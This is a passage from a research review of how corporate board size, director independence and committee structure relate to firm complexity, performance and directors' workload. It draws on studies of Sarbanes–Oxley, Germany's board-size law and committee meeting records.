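These results suggest that diversified and research-intensive companies can change their boards in opposite directions in response to complexity. They are weaker evidence about whether boards can judge scientific work. None of the director types is specific to scientists or engineers, so the additional support specialists at a research-intensive company could be patent lawyers and bankers who help it raise money. The sample is also small for a comparison across six industries and several measures of complexity.

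### Complexity in the words of annual reports

*Board Size and Firm Complexity*, by Loughran, McDonald and Yang, uses a finer measure of complexity. Each company's score is the share of words in its annual report that appear on a list of 53 words. The study covers more than 75,000 firm-year observations (one company in one year) from 1995 to 2022.

The list comes from earlier work by Loughran and McDonald, who started with 374 words that suggested complicated business or information. They used a form of regression that drops words which add little to a prediction, and kept the words that best predicted the auditor's fee, the size of later earnings surprises, and the volatility of the share price after the report came out. Auditors charge more to examine a complex company, and investors make larger mistakes in forecasting its profits.

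Companies with higher scores had larger boards, even after the researchers allowed for company size, debt and age. The extra members were outside directors. These findings support the main claim of Coles and colleagues with a measure that does not depend on how managers divide the company into segments and over a period nearly three times as long.

The pattern changed when the researchers split the words into six categories.

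| Category | Examples of words | Boards of companies that use more of them |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | "carry forward", "intangibles" | Larger |
| Hedging | "derivatives", "swaps" | Larger |
| International | "global", "worldwide" | Larger |
| Organizational form | "restructure", "segments" | Larger |
| Finance | "securitized", "collateral" | Smaller |
| Legal | "lawsuit", "litigation" | Smaller |

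Loughran, McDonald and Yang attribute the difference to what each kind of complexity requires. Foreign markets and reorganizations require broad knowledge and discussion, which a larger board can provide. Lawsuits and financial instruments often involve specialized, confidential matters, which a small group can handle more quickly and watch more closely.

This explanation is plausible, but the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain. A company facing a major lawsuit might want to add a director who is a lawyer, and derivatives are as specialized as securitized loans. Frequent legal words might also be a sign of a company in trouble, which some board candidates would avoid. The finance result is surprising given that Linck and colleagues found larger boards at companies with more debt. Both can be true, since the newer study held the amount of debt constant, and a company can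 owe a lot through plain bank loans or a little through complicated securities.

The three researchers also found that companies with larger boards had a lower Q on average, as Yermack had. The link between board size and Q was more favorable at companies with more accounting, hedging or organizational complexity, and less favorable at companies with more financial complexity. They conclude that larger boards raise the value of companies that need broad advice. However, a more favorable link could also mean that a large board only does less harm at these companies. Which reading is right depends on how the size of this effect compares with the average penalty.

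The score is a share of all the words in the report, so a research company that adds thirty pages about its clinical trials will score lower, although its business is no simpler. The term "carry forward" can also refer to past losses that a company may deduct from future taxable profits, so a biotech company that has never made a profit may use it often without having complicated accounts. Loughran (2026) still lists the study as a working paper, so the estimates may change.

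### Why research-intensive firms seem to be an exception

According to these studies, complex firms have more outside directors. But Linck and colleagues also say in their summary that companies with high R&D spending have smaller and less independent boards. The two statements seem to conflict, because a company that does a lot of research can be harder to understand than a conglomerate.

The findings conflict partly because researchers define complexity differently, and most of them do not count research as a form of it. A company that expands into Brazil can recruit a director who already knows Brazil, but an outside director at a company developing a new kind of drug may need months of study before being useful.

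Results can also depend on whether researchers count inside directors or measure their share of the board. Two insiders make up 17 percent of a twelve-member board but 29 percent of a seven-member board. Many research-intensive companies are small, so they would tend to have small boards even if research had no effect on board size.

The evidence that research itself reduces the number of outsiders is weaker than the summary suggests. Linck and colleagues found no significant link between R&D and board size, and companies with more R&D had a slightly higher share of outside directors (see the last row of the earlier table), which they acknowledge goes against their prediction. The negative association comes from an index that combines R&D with share-price volatility and the ratio of market to book value. In the separate estimates, higher volatility and a higher market-to-book ratio were both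 linked to smaller boards, so these two measures could account for the negative association without R&D. When Linck and colleagues split the companies by size, the index was linked to a lower share of outsiders only among medium-sized companies.

But their separate estimates may also understate the role of research. Research companies tend to have a high market-to-book ratio because most R&D is missing from their book value, so when a regression includes both R&D and the ratio, the effect of research can show up in the ratio's coefficient. Linck and colleagues also recorded zero R&D for companies that reported no figure, though Koh and Reeb showed that some such companies do research.

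Coles and colleagues report some evidence that R&D-intensive companies have a higher fraction of insiders on their boards, and that Tobin's Q in these companies rises with that fraction. This fits the idea that insiders' knowledge is more valuable there. However, book value leaves out much of the value of R&D, which also raises Q. The companies that do the most research may therefore have both the highest Q and the most insiders, even if the insiders add no value.

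Lehn and colleagues had no consistent R&D data for their long period, so they used the market-to-book ratio as a sign of growth opportunities. They found that companies with a higher ratio had smaller boards and a larger share of insiders. But the ratio can be high for other reasons. Coca-Cola, one of the 82 companies, has a valuable brand that is largely missing from its book value.

Lehn and colleagues illustrate their argument by comparing the biotech company Genentech with the manufacturer Honeywell. In July 2007 Genentech was worth $80 billion and had seven directors, four of them with PhDs and another with a medical degree. Honeywell was worth $47 billion and had twelve directors. Lehn and colleagues suggest that Genentech needed quick decisions and directors with a strong incentive to monitor. But the Swiss drug company Roche owned a majority of Genentech's shares at the time. A majority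 owner can oversee a company directly and has a large say in who joins the board, so the difference between the boards may have had little to do with science.

Research-intensive companies probably had a somewhat higher share of insiders on their boards in the 1990s, but there is little direct evidence that R&D spending by itself made boards smaller. The pattern for insiders may not hold today, since most US boards now have only one insider.

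### Whether board size affects a company's value

Even a reliable link between board size and Q would not show that adding directors changes a company's value. If every company already had the best board for its circumstances, similar companies would have similar boards, and researchers could not compare similar companies with different boards. Linck and colleagues note that the results of Coles and colleagues make sense if some companies do not have the best board size, perhaps because changing a board is costly. A complex company that needs twelve directors but has only nine would then be worth less than a similar company with twelve.

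Another possible explanation is that firm value affects board size. A complex company with a high share price can use its shares to buy other businesses, and acquisitions tend to enlarge the board. Low value could also lead to a larger board, since some distressed companies add directors.

Lehn and colleagues found that the link between board size and market-to-book ratio depended on the method they used. When they treated board size as given, companies with larger boards had lower ratios, as in Yermack's study, but only when company size was measured by market value rather than sales. When they used a two-stage method to account for companies choosing their own boards, the link became weakly positive, and board size had no clear link with operating profit margins.

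This undermines a causal reading of Yermack's result but does not establish the opposite. The two-stage method requires a variable that affects board size but is otherwise unrelated to performance. Lehn and colleagues relied partly on each company's market-to-book ratio five years earlier, which probably helps predict its current ratio regardless of who sits on the board.

A German law allows a comparison that is closer to an experiment. Since 1976 it has required supervisory boards to have at least 12 members at companies with 2,000 to 10,000 employees in Germany, and at least 16 at those with 10,000 to 20,000. Jenter and colleagues compared companies on either side of the 10,000-employee threshold between 1987 and 2016. A company with 10,200 employees should be much like one with 9,800, except that it must have a larger board.

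Return on assets, which is profit before interest and taxes divided by total assets, was 2.3 to 3.5 percentage points lower just above the threshold. Q, which averaged 1.35, was 0.17 to 0.23 lower. The effect of having a large board could be greater, because many companies below the threshold had 16 or more directors anyway, and crossing the threshold raised the probability of having a large board by only 33 to 42 percentage points. Adjusting for this gives a drop in return on assets of 5 to 6 percentage points, but that estimate is imprecise.

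Jenter and colleagues found a similar decline when they compared companies before and after the law took effect. They also found that companies with large boards had lower profit margins and investors reacted less favorably to their acquisitions. They found no sign that these boards paid executives more or replaced CEOs less often. This is some evidence against the idea that large boards do worse mainly because they are worse at disciplining managers, although many of these estimates are too imprecise to rule it out.

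The samples are small, with 67 companies in the main comparison and 38 affected companies in the 1970s comparison. Some companies might also have kept their workforce below 10,000 to avoid a larger board. Jenter and colleagues found no signs of this but could not rule it out.

This is better evidence than any simple correlation that large boards can do harm. It may still be consistent with the findings of Coles and colleagues, although a company with 10,000 employees in one country is likely to be complex in their sense. The German boards already had at least 12 members, whereas boards in the US sample averaged about 10. The law requires four additional members, two representing shareholders and two who are employees of the company, so the change is not the same as adding four outside experts. The estimates also mainly concern companies that would have preferred a smaller board. They are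 a good reason not to force large boards on companies, but a complex US company that chooses to expand from nine directors to twelve could still benefit.

### What board size shows about workload

None of these researchers measured how many hours directors worked, and the number of directors is a poor substitute. In July 2007 Walmart had 15 directors and a market value of $197 billion, according to Lehn and colleagues. Cost-U-Less, a retailer with 11 warehouse stores in island markets, had 6 directors and was worth $44 million. That is about $13 billion per director at Walmart and $7 million at Cost-U-Less, a ratio of about 1,800 to 1. Managers, auditors and staff absorb most of the difference in workload, but a board two and a half times as large probably did not absorb the rest, so each Walmart director probably had more work.

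The 82 long-lived companies show the same mismatch over time. Their average board had 12.4 members in 1935, 14.5 in 1960 and 11.2 in 2000. Over that period, the average market value per director rose from $137 million to $2.5 billion in constant dollars, and the average number of states in which a company operated rose from 6 to 18. Lehn and colleagues infer that directors' responsibilities grew and their work became more complex. Market value exaggerates the change, since a higher share price does not by itself create more work, but the growth in operations suggests that directors' work did increase to some extent.

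The mix of directors at these companies also changed between 1960 and 2000. Boards shrank by more than three members on average, but the number of insiders fell from 6.0 to 1.8, so the number of outsiders rose by about one. Outsiders therefore had more fellow outsiders to share committee work with, but far fewer colleagues who knew the business at first hand. Someone looking only at board size would see just that there were fewer people to do the work.

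Several of these samples also leave out industries in which complexity matters a lot. Linck and colleagues excluded financial firms and utilities because they are regulated, and Jenter and colleagues excluded financial firms. Evidence on banks suggests that these exclusions affect the results. Adams and Mehran studied US banking companies over 34 years and found that larger boards were associated with better performance, the opposite of Yermack's result for industrial companies. They also found that adding directors who sat on the boards of a bank's subsidiaries may be valuable as the organization becomes more complex. These directors already know part of the business, which may matter more than the size of the board.

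The largest study excludes utilities, and therefore most owners of nuclear power plants. Regulation could also affect the size of these companies' boards. Lehn and colleagues cite research showing that airline boards became smaller after the United States deregulated the industry in 1978. They reason that companies in stable, regulated markets have less need for quick decisions and so can have larger boards. A nuclear utility might have a large board for that reason alone, regardless of how hard its plants are to oversee.

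## What happened when US rules forced boards to change

Most of the companies in these studies chose their own boards, so a company's performance could have shaped its board instead of the other way round. In 2002 and 2003, new US rules took away part of that choice. The energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom had collapsed amid accounting scandals, and Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which became law on July 30, 2002.

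The act requires every member of a listed company's audit committee to be independent. The NYSE then adopted requirements for an independent board majority and independent committees, and Nasdaq, the other main US stock exchange, adopted similar ones. This was an odd remedy for Enron, where 11 of the 14 directors were independent when it failed (Tung, 2011, *The Puzzle of Independent Directors*). But the rules gave researchers something closer to an experiment than anything they had before.

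### Why a forced change is more informative

A company may add outside directors for a reason, such as a run of losses, that could also affect its later profits. When a new law requires the change, the company needs no such reason, so if its results then diverge from those of similar companies that already complied, the new directors are a likelier cause. In *Shock-Based Causal Inference in Corporate Finance and Accounting Research*, Atanasov and Black (2015) reviewed studies that link governance to company value and other outcomes. They judged that only a small minority gave convincing evidence of cause and effect, mostly by using outside shocks such as new legal rules.

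*When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007) found that 36 percent of the companies studied did not meet the act's audit committee standard in 2000. Outside directors held a majority on about 76 percent of boards that year and on 94 percent in 2005.

Some of this would have happened anyway, because boards had been adding outsiders for years. Companies in which one owner holds more than half the votes were exempt from the majority rule. Linck, Netter and Yang (2008), in *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, found that after 2001 the share of outside directors rose by about 4.5 percentage points more at companies subject to the rules than at exempt ones. Boards also grew, mainly at companies where insiders had been the majority. These companies seem to have added outsiders more than they removed insiders, perhaps because they still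 needed the insiders' knowledge.

### More work, higher pay and more lawyers

Linck and colleagues also measured how directors' work changed. Their broadest data cover more than 8,000 companies, but they had to collect committee meeting records by hand, so those figures come from 90 randomly chosen companies, 30 in each size group.

| Measure | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit committee meetings a year, small companies | 2.6 | 5.1 |
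| Audit committee meetings a year, medium-sized companies | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Audit committee meetings a year, large companies | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| Full board meetings a year, large companies | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Median pay per director, S&P 1500 companies (2004 dollars) | $74,488 | $112,745 |
| Median liability insurance premium, 27 New York companies | $142,800 | $360,000 |
| Sitting executives as a share of S&P 1500 directors | 51% | 42% |
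| Lawyers and consultants as a share of S&P 1500 directors | 6% | 9% |

Most of the extra meetings were in committees. At the large companies, the board and its three main committees together met about 16 times in 2001 and more than 23 times in 2004, although the full board did not meet more often. The act also requires managers and auditors to report on the company's controls over financial reporting, which gave audit committees more to review. Small companies had fewer people to share the work, and by 2004 a third of their independent directors sat on all three committees.

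Directors' pay rose by 51 percent in three years, compared with 24 percent for CEOs. Linck and colleagues attribute this to companies needing more independent directors just as longer hours and greater legal risk made the job less attractive. Directors earned more when boards met more often, and this relationship did not change after the act, which suggests that companies were paying for more work rather than paying a higher rate for the same work. But this test counted only full board meetings, and most of the increase in work was elsewhere.

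The legal risk was partly perceived, since the act did not directly change the law on directors' liability. But in January 2005, former directors of Enron and WorldCom had to pay more than $20 million of their own money to settle shareholder lawsuits. Insurance premiums rose sharply, though it is hard to say by how much. The New York sample is tiny, and the coverage its policies provided may have changed. A broader industry index rose by 55 percent over the same three years, far less than the New York median.

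The cost was highest relative to sales at small companies, which paid directors $3.19 for every $1,000 of sales in 2004, ten times the $0.32 that large companies paid. The ratio would be even higher for a young research company with almost no sales.

The new recruits had mostly legal, financial or general business backgrounds. Retired executives, financiers and lawyers took a larger share of board seats, while the share held by academics, some of whom may have been scientists, rose only from 4.0 to 4.8 percent. There was no separate category for engineers. The added work mainly concerned accounts and compliance, so an audit committee could meet twice as often without learning much more about the company's technology. Linck and colleagues leave open whether the new duties left directors less time to advise on strategy.

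### Where outsiders helped and where they hurt

Duchin and colleagues tested whether the additional outsiders improved performance, and whether the effect depended on how hard the company was for an outsider to understand. The final version of their paper, *When are outside directors effective?*, appeared in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2010. The estimates here come from the 2007 draft, which has the same main conclusion.

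They estimated each company's information cost from the work of stock analysts, who also have to judge a company from outside. They used three measures:

- The number of analysts who forecast the company's earnings, adjusted for its size. More analysts suggest that more information is available.
- The gap between the average forecast and actual quarterly earnings per share, scaled by the company's assets.
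- The amount of disagreement among the forecasts.

The index averages each company's ranks on the measures and runs from 1 (low information cost) to 3 (high).

Companies that had failed the audit committee standard in 2000 raised their share of outside directors by 11.3 percentage points more than other companies by 2005, or about one seat on a ten-member board. Duchin and colleagues used this predicted increase, instead of each company's actual increase, to explain changes in performance. This is meant to separate the forced changes from those that companies made for their own reasons.

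On average, adding outside directors had no clear effect, but the effect differed greatly between companies. The table shows the estimated effect of raising the share of outside directors by 10 percentage points.

| Information cost | Return on assets | Tobin's Q | Stock return, 2000–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.9 percentage points higher | 19 percent higher | 88 percentage points higher |
| Medium | No clear effect | 6 percent lower | No clear effect |
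| High | 3.9 percentage points lower | 31 percent lower | 69 percentage points lower |

Harris and Raviv's model would predict this if outsiders at some companies find it too hard to become informed. If every company had already had the best board for its circumstances, a rule that forced it to change could only have done harm, yet companies that outsiders can easily understand gained. Duchin and colleagues allow for the possibility that some CEOs like having insiders in control and so keep more of them on the board than shareholders would want. In that case, the law corrects the CEO's choice at companies that outsiders can easily understand.

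Before the rules changed, companies seem to have taken information cost into account when choosing their boards. In 1996, the share of independent directors was 6.9 percentage points lower at companies with high information costs than at companies with low ones. By 2005, the gap had narrowed to 2.0 points. If the estimates are right, the rules made boards more alike when they should have differed more.

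But the estimates are suspiciously large. The average return on assets in the sample was about 15 percent, so giving one more seat in ten to an outsider would cut a high-cost company's profitability by about a quarter. For boards that passed from insider to outsider control, the estimated drop in Q at high-cost companies was about 73 percent. The method in effect uses a modest difference in boards to explain the whole difference in performance between companies that had to change and companies that did not. Anything else that set the two groups apart would inflate the result.

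The index also captures only part of what makes a company complex. Analysts forecast earnings, which can be predictable even when the business is not. A utility with a nuclear reactor and regulated prices might rank as easy to understand, and so might a drug company with no sales and a steady research budget. But the directors of either company could still face questions that earnings forecasts wouldn't help them answer.

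Information cost may also change over time. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* (Armstrong, Core and Guay, 2013) considers whether independent directors can make a company more open. If they can, a company's current information cost partly reflects its past boards. This may matter little over five years, since fewer than 2 percent of the companies that Duchin and colleagues studied moved between the low-cost and high-cost groups.

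### More patents in familiar fields

Profits and share prices are poor guides to whether a board is good for research, because research can take many years to pay off. In *Independent boards and innovation*, Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso (2017) looked at patents instead. They used regulatory changes to study companies that moved to independent boards, and distinguished how much these companies innovated from what kind of innovation they produced.

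These companies obtained more patents, made more patent claims (the statements that define what a patent protects) and received more citations from later patents, a common measure of influence. But they concentrated on familiar technologies in which many other inventors were already working. The additional citations went mainly to incremental patents that each received a moderate number, so there was little sign of more breakthroughs. For example, a battery maker might patent many improvements to its existing cells and put less effort into an untried chemistry.

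One explanation is that outsiders can count patents and compare them with a competitor's, but find it harder to judge a project that may produce nothing for ten years. Managers who expect closer monitoring therefore have reason to choose work that looks productive. This doesn't necessarily hurt shareholders, since familiar research can be more profitable than a project with little chance of success. The choice would matter more at a company whose whole value depends on one unproven idea.

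Another comparison suggests that boards may also affect how much a company invests in research. *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Donald Bowen of Virginia Tech's business school, describes companies that met the new majority rule without replacing any directors. Some existing directors qualified as independent under the rules. For example, a former executive who had left the company more than three years earlier could count as independent under the NYSE's test.

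Bowen compared these companies, which kept their directors, with others that had to bring in new ones. They performed better, and the share of their investment that went to R&D and acquisitions was 28.3 percent higher. For example, if the companies with new directors put 40 percent of their investment into these uses, the others would put in about 51 percent. He attributes the difference to closer monitoring and to the loss of directors who knew the business.

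This measure combines research with acquisitions, so it does not show how much of the difference was research. A company could spend less on R&D and still obtain more patents by choosing safer projects, so Bowen's result and that of Balsmeier and colleagues can both be true. New directors may also need time to learn, in which case some of the harm would fade. An important strength of the comparison is that both groups had directors who did not count as independent before the rules, and Bowen argues that it was effectively random which companies could reclassify them.

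### Whether the companies were comparable

A forced change is a good test only if the companies that had to change were otherwise similar to those that did not. But the companies that had to change were those that had kept insiders or people with business ties on their audit committees, and their reasons for doing so could also have affected their performance.

In *The Trouble with Instruments*, Atanasov and Black (2021) reanalyzed the data of Duchin and colleagues after matching the two groups of companies more closely. Among comparable companies, having failed the standard in 2000 no longer reliably predicted a larger increase in outside directors. Without that link, the method cannot be used to estimate how outside directors affect performance. Atanasov and Black also found that, before the rules, the two groups already had different trends in performance or other important characteristics.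 Duchin and colleagues replied to an earlier version in 2015, but Atanasov and Black kept their conclusion in the published paper and extended it to other studies that use the same rules.

The comparison runs from 2000 to 2005, which included a recession and a large fall in share prices. If the companies that failed the standard and were hard to forecast had also been more exposed to the downturn, they would have done worse regardless of who joined their boards.

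In a second reanalysis, *How important is corporate governance?*, Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2023) reasoned that if boards affect performance, knowing about a company's board should help predict its results. Using data from 2001 to 2016, they trained a machine learning model made of many simple decision trees on the earlier years and tested it on the last three. In training, the error in predicting return on assets was 0.086 when the model used only the company's size and previous return. Adding more than a hundred facts about governance left the error at 0.086.

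Applying the method to the setting of Duchin and colleagues produced no evidence that forced changes in board independence predicted performance. The method is well suited to finding effects that depend on another variable, such as information cost, so it should have detected opposite effects even if they canceled out on average. It could still have missed a small effect, because company results vary for many other reasons.

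In *Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance*, Wintoki, Linck and Netter (2012) used a dynamic method, which allows a company's board to depend on its past performance, instead of relying on a change in the law. They found no causal effect of board structure on performance. Suppose a company has a bad year, adds two outsiders and then recovers, but would have recovered anyway. In a simple comparison, the outsiders would appear to have caused the recovery, while a dynamic method first accounts for the bad year. The result does not rule out that outsiders help some companies and hurt others. It also conflicts less with Duchin and colleagues' finding than it seems to, since they too found no clear effect on average.

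After these reanalyses, the claim that outside directors harm companies that are hard to understand rests more on theory than on this test. Bowen's comparison gives the claim some separate support, but he did not sort companies by how hard they are to understand.

Even with perfectly matched companies, researchers could not be sure that the number of outside directors caused any differences they found. Adams points out that the reforms changed several things at once, and that a company whose board already had an independent majority might still have had to reorganize its committees. As a result, few US companies were entirely unaffected by the reforms and could serve as a clean comparison.

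The committee rules themselves could explain some of the harm. *Death by Committee?* (Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin, 2016) reports that boards handed more of their work to committees made up entirely of independent directors, which may have hindered communication with insiders, and that average Q fell by 4.1 percent after the reforms. Excluding insiders from meetings would do the most damage where only they understand the business. A company that outsiders find hard to understand might therefore have suffered because its outside directors met separately, in which case it would have done better with the same directors but a different committee structure.

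### Accidents are too rare for these tests

None of these studies looks separately at companies that operate hazardous technology, and Linck and colleagues left utilities out of their main samples. Including more such companies would not have helped much, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose 100 companies each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster every year, and better directors would halve that risk. Over five years, the expected number of disasters would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. In either case there would most likely be no disaster, so a researcher would see no difference.

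The usual measures of performance could even be misleading. Directors who insisted on replacing worn pipes or shutting a plant for inspection would help by preventing an accident, but they would lower the plant's profits in most years. In a five-year comparison of return on assets, they would appear to have harmed the company.

Banks are a partial exception, because the 2008 financial crisis hit many of them at once. Adams cites several studies in which banks with more independent boards fared worse. Boards were not randomly assigned to those banks, and independent directors may have pressed for risks that shareholders wanted at the time. Still, the studies give little reason to assume that a board chosen for its independence will be good at spotting a rare disaster.

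## Records of how boards divide and absorb their workload

US companies must disclose who sits on each board committee and how often the board and its committees met during the year. These records give a better idea of directors' work than board size does. Researchers have used them to study what happens when a few directors do most of the monitoring, and whether boards have spent more time on their work as their duties have grown.

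### When the same directors fill the committees

*Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2009) covers 2,051 S&P 1500 companies from 1998 to 2006, a total of 10,636 firm-years. The average board had about nine members, six of them independent. About 57 percent of boards were internally busy, meaning that most of their independent directors served on at least two of the three monitoring committees. On 22 percent of boards, most of the independent directors sat on the boards of three or more companies.

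The pay and prestige of a seat on another company's board give a director a reason to find more hours for it. Faleye and colleagues argue that an additional committee at the same company brings little of either, so the director takes the hours from other work for that company, especially advice on strategy. Directors may also put monitoring first because they fear lawsuits. In a 2007 survey by the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles, 84 percent of directors said that, at least to some extent, they were spending more time on monitoring and less on strategy.

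Internally busy boards seemed to monitor more closely. Their companies were 1.5 percentage points more likely to change CEO in a given year, compared with an average rate of 12.2 percent. After a large drop in the share price relative to the market, the chance of a change rose by 3.3 points at these companies and by 1.2 points at others. But these figures include retirements, and forced departures are much rarer, so the figures are only an indirect sign that boards were removing weak CEOs.

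CEO pay at these companies was about 4.6 percent lower than at others, after allowing for size, performance and risk, but it was no more closely tied to results. Their accounts also contained fewer unexplained adjustments to profit. Researchers treat such adjustments as a sign of manipulation.

To test the quality of boards' advice, Faleye and colleagues looked at 776 acquisitions worth at least $150 million. In the three days around the announcement, the buyer's share price did 1.5 percentage points worse if its board was internally busy. The chance that the price would rise relative to the market, which averaged 47.7 percent, was 9.8 percentage points lower for these buyers.

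Companies with internally busy boards also had a lower Tobin's Q, by 0.11 on an average of 2.10. The gap was 0.1223 at companies with a high need for advice and 0.0203 at those with a low need. The researchers measured the need for advice with a complexity index based on the work of Coles and colleagues, but the index gives much more weight to R&D and intangible assets than to the number of business and geographic segments. The companies with the largest gaps were therefore probably more like drug and software companies than conglomerates.

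Part of this gap could reflect the generally high Q of research companies, since the same percentage loss takes more points off a high Q than a low one. A 5 percent loss is 15 points for a company with a Q of 3, but 7.5 points for one with a Q of 1.5. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the companies with a high need for advice would have to have a Q six times that of the others.

Faleye and colleagues published the final version of the study in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2011. They reported the same pattern and also found that companies with internally busy boards invested less in R&D and obtained lower-quality patents. The losses in innovation, acquisition performance and value were all greater at companies that needed more advice. These companies also took longer to complete acquisitions, a difference that could have been due to chance in the 2009 version.

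The innovation result suggests a problem beyond directors' lack of time. Faleye and colleagues reason that a CEO will take on a risky project only if the board seems supportive, and that intense monitoring makes routine projects look safer. Balsmeier and colleagues found a shift toward familiar technologies, which also fits this explanation. If it is right, giving directors more hours would not be enough to restore innovation.

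Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a struggling company may need more monitoring. The researchers therefore used each company's committee assignments from the start of the period to explain its value in later years, and found a similar result. Recent poor results are thus less likely to explain the pattern, but a company could already have had both a small board and long-standing problems when the period began. A second test used committee size and the share of independent directors in 1998 to predict which boards would be internally busy. This test is weakened by the possibility that both factors affect a company's value in other ways.

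### Keeping some directors free to advise

Some boards keep an independent director off all three monitoring committees. Faleye and colleagues found that at least one such director was associated with a Q 8.6 points higher, nearly offsetting the 9.7-point loss associated with an internally busy board in the same estimate. The association was clear only for directors who had served for more than a year. New directors often have no committee seats while they learn about the company.

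A board can free some directors from committee work without recruiting anyone. Suppose it has five independent directors and three committees of three, with nine seats to fill. It could give four directors two seats each and the fifth one. Or three directors could serve on all three committees, leaving two free to advise on strategy. The board is internally busy either way, and the amount of committee work is the same. But the second arrangement gives three directors a heavy load, and the other two may miss what the committees learn.

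A larger board has more ways to arrange its work. Among boards with fewer than nine members, 65.5 percent were internally busy, compared with 41.9 percent of larger boards. Being internally busy was associated with a loss of 18.1 points of Q for a seven-member board and 7.7 points for a ten-member board. Yermack's comparison of board size and Q could not reveal this possible advantage of larger boards.

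### More meetings without insiders

A committee made up entirely of outside directors may monitor more freely but hear less from executives. Adams and colleagues measured how much work had moved into such committees by using software to extract meeting records from proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before a vote. Their 2016 draft covers more than 30,000 firm-years from 1996 to 2010. Assuming full attendance, the average director attended 7.3 board meetings and 6.0 committee meetings a year.

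Total committee meetings per company rose from about 11 a year to about 20 around the time of the 2002 reforms, while the average board size and number of committees hardly changed. The increase was nearly as large at companies that already met the new rules, so their boards also changed how they worked, even though they looked the same.

In the final version, published in 2021, Adams and colleagues report that committees made up only of outside directors accounted for 25 percent of all director meetings in 1996 and 45 percent in 2010. Over the same period, committee work's share of board activity rose from about 40 to about 60 percent for outside directors and fell from about 35 to about 23 percent for insiders.

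An executive can attend such a committee as a guest, but a guest has different incentives from a member. If the committee is deciding whether to approve a new factory, a finance chief who is a member can vote against it, while one who is a guest can influence the decision only through the information he or she provides, and so has more reason to leave out inconvenient facts. The outside directors may also do less research of their own, because people who already agree have less need to persuade one another with evidence.

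Adams and colleagues looked for signs of lost information in directors' purchases of their own company's shares. When more of a board's work took place in outsider-only committees, investors reacted less favorably to outside directors' purchases, and the shares they bought did worse in the following months. In the 2016 draft, insiders' purchases showed the opposite pattern. A general decline in the company is therefore a less likely explanation, since it should have hurt both groups. Still, directors can buy shares for other reasons, such as to show confidence in a new CEO.

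Investors' reactions to acquisitions were also weaker, by 0.72 percent for a typical difference (one standard deviation) in the use of these committees. The published estimate of the loss in Q from the increase around the 2002 reforms is 2.49 percent when the researchers count meetings and 0.45 percent when they count the responsibilities companies assign to committees. The estimate in the 2016 draft was 4.1 percent. All three estimates show a loss in Q, but its size remains very uncertain.

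Faleye and colleagues and Adams and colleagues both found that companies whose independent directors did a lot of committee work made worse acquisitions. The first group emphasizes lost time and trust, while the second emphasizes lost information. The remedies for these problems differ. Recruiting more independent directors would spread the committee work but still leave insiders out of the discussion. Some information might be recovered by letting insiders take part while only independent directors vote, though this would not shorten the meetings.

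### More duties in the same number of meetings

Shapira and colleagues argue that the demands on boards have kept growing while boards' capacity has not. Many of the new duties come from regulators. Banks' boards, for example, must oversee efforts to prevent money laundering, and a settlement required the drug company Eli Lilly to have a board committee on health care rules, meeting at least quarterly.

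Courts have added to the pressure on boards. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court criticized the board of the ice cream maker Blue Bell for having no committee responsible for food safety and no regular schedule for discussing it. Two years later another Delaware court faulted Boeing's board for spending more minutes on public relations than on safety after the first crash of a 737 MAX. Shapira and colleagues reviewed memos that law firms wrote after such rulings and found advice to set up new committees and schedule regular reports.

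The table compares their figures with those for the years around the 2002 reforms. Some of the earlier figures come from *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight*, an article by Faleye and co-authors in MIT Sloan Management Review.

| Measure | Source | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All committee meetings a year, broad sample | Adams and colleagues | About 11 before the 2002 reforms | About 20 afterward |
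| Meetings of the three main committees, 40 S&P 500 companies | MIT Sloan Management Review | 12 in 2000 | 19 in 2011 |
| Share of S&P 1500 boards that were internally busy | MIT Sloan Management Review | 48% in 2000 | 61% in 2011 |
| Average board size, S&P 500 | Shapira and colleagues | 10.8 in 2015 | 10.8 in 2024 |
| Full board meetings a year, S&P 500 | Shapira and colleagues | 8.1 a decade before | 7.7 in 2024 |
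| Board and committee meetings a year, 24 largest S&P 500 companies | Shapira and colleagues | 37.8 in 2015 | 34.9 in 2023 |

Boards responded to the reforms by holding many more committee meetings, so their capacity has not always been fixed. The increase seems to have stopped in the past decade. The 24 largest companies held about 33 board and committee meetings a year in 2005, fewer than in either later year. Shapira and colleagues also report that committees across the S&P 500 met slightly less often in 2024 than five or ten years earlier. Their claim that capacity has failed to keep up is therefore better supported for the past decade than for the whole period since 2002.

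In 2018, Amazon made its nominating committee responsible for overseeing environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. The committee had met four times a year before the change, met five times the following year, and then went back to four. The defense company Lockheed Martin gave similar duties to its governance committee in the same year, and that committee continued to meet four times a year.

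Shapira and colleagues conclude that the new work must have displaced older work, but they counted meetings, not hours. If Amazon's committee had lengthened its meetings from two hours to three, it would have met for 50 percent longer with no change in the count. Their evidence rules out a large increase in the number of meetings, but not an increase in the time directors spent together.

A board can also create a new committee instead of adding duties to an old one. Shapira and colleagues checked the filings of every S&P 500 company for 2024 and found that 14.9 percent had a technology committee, 12.9 percent had an ESG committee and 2.4 percent had a cybersecurity committee. Almost all of these committees were less than ten years old. Most companies therefore handle these subjects in the full board or an existing committee.

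### What happens before and during meetings

Shapira and colleagues also interviewed eight directors and board advisers between June and November 2025. One said that a director of a fairly small S&P 500 company must read 800 pages before each meeting. In a study by a board advisory firm, the papers for a large company's meeting came to about 600 pages, and directors spent three to four hours on them. That is 18 to 24 seconds a page, so they must skip or skim much of the material.

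Shapira and colleagues call this problem information overload, and it may be getting worse. In the same firm's surveys, 57 percent of respondents had trouble finding the key messages in their papers in 2024, up from 50 percent a year earlier. Firms that sell advice to boards stand to gain from such findings, but the reading time fits what the interviewees described.

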